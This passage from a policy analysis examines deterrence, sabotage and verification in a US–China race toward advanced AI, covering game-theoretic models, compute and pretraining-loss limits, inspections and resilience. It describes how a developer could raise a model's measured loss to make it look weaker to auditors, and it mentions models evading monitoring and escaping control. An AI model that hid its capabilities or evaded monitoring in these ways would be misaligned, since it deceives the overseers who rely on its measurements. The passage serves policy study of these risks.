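In a simplified version of this logic, most strikes can hit states that weren't arming. If the rival never armed in secret, there would be no reason to strike it, and if nobody ever struck, the rival would gain by arming in secret. In equilibrium, the rival arms just often enough for a strike to break even. This happens with probability K/L, where K is what the attacker loses by striking and L is what a strike saves it if the rival is arming. If L is 20K, the rival arms 5% of the time, so 19 out of 20 strikes hit a state that wasn't arming. A better sabotage tool would lower K, which would deter more secret projects but also raise the share of strikes that were mistakes.

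Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had failed to convince the United States that it had no weapons of mass destruction, and investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion.

AI fits the hidden case better than the visible one, since outsiders can photograph data centers but rarely see software improvements. It is also harder than the hidden case because both states in the model know what counts as arming, while an AI developer may not know whether its next system would cross the threshold. Even complete openness about its plans might therefore not reassure anyone.

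### Experiments with a hidden tipping point

In an experiment published in 2012 and motivated by climate change, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what people do when they don't know where danger begins. Members of a group could contribute some of their own money to prevent a disaster that would cost all of them. Groups usually avoided the disaster when they knew how much they needed to contribute, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only a wide range in which the target lay. Uncertainty about how much the disaster would cost made little difference.

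A simplified example shows how uncertainty about a threshold can weaken cooperation. Ten people must together contribute 150 one-dollar tokens or each will lose $15. If they are exactly on target, anyone who holds back a token saves $1 but loses $15, so everyone has a good reason to pay. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 tokens. Holding back one token saves a person $1 and raises the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which costs each of the ten people 15 cents on average. The group therefore loses $1.50 to save one member $1, so each person gains by holding back even though they would all do better if everyone paid.

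In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a sharp dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often succeeded, and wide ones, where they almost always failed. In the simplified example, the line is at a width of 15 tokens, where one token changes the chance of disaster by a fifteenth and so is worth exactly a dollar to its holder. Narrowing the range from 100 tokens to 50 would therefore change nothing. If AI thresholds work in the same way, research that halves the uncertainty about where danger begins might not change how governments behave.

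The comparison holds best for the risk that humans lose control of an advanced AI, because that disaster would harm everyone. It holds less well for a race to dominate, because players in the experiment could not win a prize by crossing the threshold or attack each other. Those differences probably make cooperation harder for states than it was for the players. But a race with two main competitors leaves less room for free riding than a group of ten, since each side bears a larger share of the harm it causes.

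### Two models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show in a different way how beliefs about the threshold affect cooperation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose a steady pace or an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk of catastrophe. A country that stays steady while the other accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, and racing is the best choice whatever the other country does if

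(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%, the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16. If c is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would be better off if neither did. If c is above 16, each prefers a steady pace if the other keeps one too. But mutual racing is also stable, so the countries still need some way to trust each other.

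In a version with many rounds, the countries choose a pace and keep to it until AGI arrives. Let q be the chance that it arrives in any round, and let D be how much more a country earns per round by staying steady than by racing while its rival stays steady. Mutual restraint can then last if

q / (1 − q) × (16 − c) < D

With c at 6 and D at 2, restraint holds only if q is below one in six. The left side is 1.1 when q is 10% and 4.3 when q is 30%. In the worked example, the chance that the rival was within six months of the threshold ranged from 6% to 35%, depending on what the analyst assumed about hidden models, theft and speed. Two competent analysts could therefore give their governments opposite advice about whether restraint was safe.

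Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and view of the risks, so their model can't show what happens when one misjudges the other. They note that in every version of the model, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will, which suggests a misjudgment could start a race neither side wanted.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage as an option. In this model, mutual cooperation brings the fastest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition less stable. Risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, can make cooperation possible again.

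### Fear of provoking a response

Uncertainty about the other side's response can make deterrence more stable. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on threats that leave something to chance. A government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose over a minor dispute, because it would be destroying itself, but it can take steps that make an unintended war somewhat more likely. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. People can stand safely at the edge of a sharp cliff, but on a slope they can't tell which step will make them slip, so they have reason to stop early.

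Hendrycks and Khoja reason similarly in their example of the American power grid, but they accept that this reasoning has limits. They think a threat to respond to something as vague as "AGI" would not shape a rival's behavior, so governments should keep discussing which developments they would find unacceptable. If talks fail, a government can use a small act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far, before anyone escalates further.

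How well an ambiguous line works depends on what is at stake for the developer. Imagine that a developer can climb through ten levels of ability, and that sabotage would cost it 100. If it knows that the other side will strike at level 8, it stops at level 7. If it knows only that the strike will come at some level from 5 to 10, all equally likely, the result depends on the value of each level:

| Value of each level | Stops at, with a known line at 8 | Stops at, with an unknown line | Chance of sabotage on the way to an unknown line |
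|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Level 7 | Level 4 | None |
| 50 | Level 7 | Level 7, unless struck earlier | 50% |

When each level is worth 10, moving up to level 5 carries a one-in-six chance of losing 100 for a gain of 10, so the developer stops at level 4, three levels earlier than it would under a clear line. When each level is worth 50, the gamble looks worthwhile all the way to level 7. The ambiguous line then restrains the developer no more than a clear one would, and half the time it leads to sabotage that a clear line would have prevented. Rivals in a race for superintelligence may well see the stakes as closer to the second case.

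Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken escalation. They blame the race to build superintelligence, not MAIM, and add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Governments would fear a rival's breakthrough even without MAIM, but a policy of preventive sabotage affects how they act on that fear, so it is partly responsible for false alarms.

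### When knowing more makes things worse

Knowing where a rival stands can make an AI race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a strong reason to skip precautions. Uncertainty weakens that reason, because the team might be so far ahead or behind that skipping them would gain it little.

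This result is about accidents during a race, not attacks, and Abraham and colleagues note that the model leaves out what motivates the players' investments. The result still weakens the assumption that transparency always helps. Publishing a score that shows a close race could make both sides less likely to attack over a false alarm but more likely to release an unsafe system.

Better information could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect that without concrete evidence, many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be much more likely if it became evident that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Uncertainty might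 therefore protect a project from attack even when it really is dangerous. That would help keep the peace in the short run, but it would not necessarily benefit the state that holds back.

Rendall and colleagues don't think uncertainty is safe overall. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is stronger. A government may also enter a confrontation without knowing that an earlier cyberattack has weakened it. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

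### Whether faster or slower progress would help

In a chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps concludes that fast progress could be safer than slow progress, provided that rivals can see it, because a shorter period of uncertainty would give them fewer chances to misjudge each other. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to predict how an opponent would interpret a move.

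Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union became steadier after 1962. Both sides had clearer information, but they also built forces that could survive a first strike, which made uncertainty about an attack less frightening. AGI development has no obvious equivalent to these forces.

The argument also depends on what Kreps calls a moderate level of transparency, in which major governments and competing companies can see information such as benchmark results and the scale of training. In 2026, progress sped up without becoming that visible, as with OpenAI's faster pretraining. Faster progress of this kind shortens the ambiguous period but makes each month of delay in outsiders' information more damaging.

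In a separate chapter, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the danger. Brundage expects competition to make companies and governments cut corners. Some companies used to hold new models back for many months, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks with them. That gives outsiders less time before release to understand what a rival has built. Brundage also notes that nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military talks, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

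Kreps and Brundage also assumed very different timelines in 2025. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of ambiguity that going faster could shorten. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. That timeline leaves little ambiguity to remove by going faster and little time to build the transparency that Kreps's argument needs.

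Mazarr expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven. If he is right, the dilemma would ease, because no single month would be the last chance to act. A state that misjudged its rival could correct the mistake later, so its ignorance would matter less. This helps only if leaders also expect gradual change, but Mazarr sees little sign so far that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden moment of defeat.

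### Whose uncertainty matters

Most of the disagreement depends on which side is uncertain. A developer has a reason to slow down if it doesn't know when others will respond, but a government has a reason to strike early if it doesn't know how close the developer is to a capability jump. In a race between two great powers, each is in both positions, so the same secrecy can make a country more cautious in its own research and more nervous about its rival's.

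Uncertainty is more likely to make deterrence stable when an attack would seriously harm the attacker, sabotage works poorly and there is time to gather more evidence. Under those conditions, a state would need to be very confident that its rival was close to a capability jump to justify a strike, and few estimates will support that much confidence. These conditions seem to hold for missile strikes between the United States and China today. Both have nuclear weapons, neither could be sure of stopping the other's AI program, and neither has strong enough evidence of the other's progress to justify a war.

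The pessimists have the better case when one of these conditions changes. If governments come to expect a takeoff lasting weeks, waiting for evidence will look reckless. If new cyberweapons make sabotage effective and hard to trace, a strike will become less risky, and a smaller chance of danger will be enough to justify one. Covert sabotage is already far less risky than a missile attack, so a mistaken estimate is more likely to lead to corrupted training data or damaged cooling systems than to open war. The victim would then have to decide whether the damage was a limited warning or the start of a larger attack, with little more information than the attacker had.

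## What a deterrent threat or agreement can be tied to

A government that can't tell where the threshold lies can tie its threats or agreements to something else, such as how many chips a rival gathers or whether it lets inspectors in. Outsiders have to be able to see the substitute early enough to respond. Relying on it should also do little harm if the danger turns out to be far off.

### Chips and data centers

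MIRI would draw the line at the production of advanced chips, or at the large concentrations of compute that frontier AI needs. States would keep each other from developing advanced AI at all, whereas MAIM aims to stop a rival in the last steps towards superintelligence. Chip factories and large data centers take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so other states would have months or years to object.

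But a limit on production would not affect existing chips. By the end of 2025 China probably had at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. To stop runs of that size, states would have to limit how each country uses the chips it already has.

Software progress would also erode any fixed limit. Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. As methods improve, the same compute produces a more capable model, so the limit has to fall to hold ability at the original level. After two years it would have to be here:

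| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Limit after two years (FLOP) | H100s for a three-month run | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 67 megawatts |
| 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,100 | 9 megawatts |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.7 megawatts |

The power figures assume the chips use as much power as those at Huawei's Horinger site. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centers below 100 megawatts, so even the largest of these could escape notice. The starting limit might also be too high, because Anthropic's chief architect says people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 凤凰网.

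Developers need far more chips to invent better methods than to use them, so a limit on a country's total compute would slow a project that does its own research much more than one that got its methods from someone else. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) raises this problem for Plan A, a proposed international agreement. Under Plan A, developers could safely publish their methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. But if a frontier model needs less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including its later training, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train one. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, and that the strongest ones may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

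MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some other benefits of advanced AI. The chips that train a frontier model can also run medical research and ordinary office software, so if the threshold were decades away, countries would give up years of those benefits for very little in return. This loss also makes the threat harder to believe, because a state would have to convince its rival that it would attack over a project that might be an ordinary cloud service. MIRI leaves open why no state has yet gone beyond export controls to stop AI progress.

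### A common limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when methods improve as well as when developers add chips. That makes it a better basis for limits, according to a METR researcher quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Loss also gives early notice, because a developer can usually predict it before a large training run. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on December 4, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

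If the danger was far off, a limit on loss would probably restrict developers less than a limit on chips, because they could keep improving their products through reinforcement learning. The first of Kaplan's three objections is that this improvement could continue under the limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a loss of about 0.90 and scored 149. A ban on models with loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan writes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", and a state that fears a rival needs the upper bound.

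Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can raise its model's loss with almost no effect on the model's real ability. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A developer could also make a smaller change and have the model always give 5% of its probability to a meaningless token. Every other probability would shrink to 95% of its former value, adding −log(0.95), or about 0.05, to the loss. The loss of OpenAI's best unreleased model would rise from 0.732 to 0.783, making it look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.761. The developer could undo the change by ignoring the extra token. An auditor would easily catch this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, as well as honest disputes over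 what counts as cheating, for example when a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

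Lorica notes that Kaplan also worries developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of improvements that a company has found but not yet used. If methods improved tenfold a year during a six-month freeze, a developer that then broke the agreement would get about 3.2 times as much effective compute from the same chips. The improvements could also leak to a rival that had never signed the agreement.

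Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be worth having, because it would slow progress for a while and developers could add other limits later. They would prefer one that also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss but add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index; how well the model can evade monitoring; and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors based at the companies would check the results. Kaplan also links the measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to develop stronger AI.

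Tying a threat or agreement to a company's speed-up would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves, but speed-up is measured less exactly. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up run from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, so if an agreement had set a limit of 2-fold, both sides would have argued over whether the company had crossed it.

### How a rival could check a reported loss

A foreign government has no reason to trust a company's reported loss. It could in principle send an inspector with a secret text that no model has been trained on. The company would run the text through its pretrained model on its own computers and give the inspector only the total loss, so it would not have to share the weights.

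The inspector could correct for differences between tokenizers by dividing each model's total loss on a text by the text's length in bytes. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 800 on a text of 4,000 bytes. One splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, so their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.89, but both have a loss of 0.20 per byte. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

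An inspector who measures a model's loss on text it has never seen would learn only that the company has a model at least that good. The company can't fake a low loss on such text, but it can easily hide a better model by running last year's instead. Testing one model therefore can't verify a limit on capability, which requires proof that no better model exists. To get that proof, the inspector would have to account for what all the company's chips had been doing, including any it rented elsewhere.

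To catch manipulation, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the company's training algorithms and data. The auditors might also train the model further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. The same access would be very valuable to competitors, and a foreign inspector who understood the material could leave with much of it memorized.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think this problem puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they contrast AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are deeply intertwined and often work identically, so inspectors could verify limits on one only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets.

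Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognizable through a "cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set common standards such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for compliant products and members could shut others out of valuable markets. This could help with ordinary military systems, but it would help less with automated AI research, because a developer can do that with the same models and chips it uses for its commercial service.

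### Lines drawn at conduct

A state could instead object to what a rival does with its AI. For example, Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at a fleet of AIs doing fully automated research. If the danger were far off, such a line would do little harm, since developers could carry on with everything else. Hendrycks expects the process to take months and to be visible from outside. MIRI objects that a state that waits until such systems are running is reacting at the last possible moment, and others think the process could move too fast for any response.

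Governments could set the threshold earlier by limiting the share of compute developers use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their compute and an independent auditor to check. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway takeoff by a year. Satellites can't distinguish these uses, so a rival state would depend on the auditor. A company that abandoned the cap could also return from 15% to 64%, more than quadrupling its research compute, without buying more chips.

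The auditor would need a definition of the research to be limited. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, so their definition would restrict some useful research even if the threshold were a long way off. They don't think it matters much how the definition classifies work that uses very little compute.

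A refusal to allow inspection is easier to see than any kind of research. The inspecting state doesn't need to know where the threshold is or what is inside the building. But a rival with nothing dangerous to hide may also refuse, to protect its trade secrets. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival has a dangerous project, and that dangerous projects refuse inspection 90% of the time and harmless ones half the time. A refusal then raises the chance that the project is dangerous only to about 9%. If inspections were so discreet that harmless projects refused only 5% of the time, a refusal would raise it to about 49%. An attack in response to a refusal is much more likely to be a mistake when inspections are intrusive.

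The state also has to get the rival to agree to inspections. MIRI thinks that threatening sabotage to get this agreement is circular, because the state can't monitor its red line until inspections begin. MIRI calls threats against unrelated targets unprecedented, and warns that the state would have to examine very carefully any information it gained through them.

A state can more easily demand access to sites it can already see, such as a very large data center, because it will know if the rival refuses. This approach doesn't cover hidden sites or rented chips. The state could also offer something in return for access. MIRI suggests combining threats with a promise to share the benefits of AI, and Karl Mueller of RAND suggests technology-sharing agreements. Such offers would work best while the rival still thinks it has more to gain from sharing than from finishing first.

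### Resilience

Two strategies from RAND are meant to make a bad estimate less harmful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The goal is to avoid disaster during the race to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

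Mazarr calls a similar strategy Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would disperse and harden its data centers, protect power grids and other infrastructure, and train people to keep essential services running during an attack. Mazarr compares this resilience to Cold War nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. A state that expects to survive a rival's surprise and be able to retaliate has less reason to attack first.

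A government can start on all this without knowing where the threshold is. Little of the money would be wasted even if the danger turned out to be far off, because a better protected power grid is also useful against criminals and storms.

The main objection is that resilience takes time to build. Mazarr assumes that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, giving defenders time to respond to each new danger. In a takeoff lasting weeks, an attacker might find new ways to break into a power grid faster than its operators could repair it. Resilience also does little to stop a rival from losing control of its own AI. Hardened data centers might make that more likely, since a reckless developer would have less reason to fear sabotage.

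Mazarr's plan also has an internal conflict. Dispersing and concealing data centers protects them from attack, but it also hides them from foreign analysts. If China did the same, the United States would find it harder to get the intelligence the plan calls for, and an agreement to limit concentrations of compute would be harder to check.

### Demonstrated restraint

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, start from what a rival fears the United States would do with a decisive advantage. They call the worst case "trampling", in which the United States uses AI to threaten another country's survival. The United States could try to convince others that it wouldn't do this even if it could. They point out that convincing others would serve American interests, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They cite the Cold War, when the United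 States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to win a war.

Uncertainty makes this strategy easier. A rival may doubt that AI could ever give a country such an advantage, that the United States is on track to get it, or that it would use it to trample others. Suppose the rival puts the chances at 30%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the previous condition holds. The risk of being trampled is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If the rival would attack once the risk reached 5%, the lowest figure in the earlier break-even examples, American promises that halved the 40% figure would cut the risk to 3% and remove the reason to attack. But if the rival became certain of the first two conditions, the risk would be 40%, and the same promises would only reduce it to 20%. Restraint is therefore most likely to work while such an advantage looks distant or doubtful.

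The simplest way for a government to show restraint is to make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment would be enough. An aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it had overwhelming power, and break it. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

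Even a sincere promise might not last, because a new president could abandon it and the prospect of dominance could change the minds of those who made it. The promise would also have to cover American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power, even though the company is private.

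Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample others even if it wanted to. These would be more convincing than promises, but some of the most effective ideas depend on technology that doesn't yet exist. A rival would also need to verify that the United States had given up the ability, which would again require inspecting secret systems. Neither promises nor these guarantees address the risk of an AI escaping its owners' control, so a rival that mainly feared an accident would still have a reason to stop the project.
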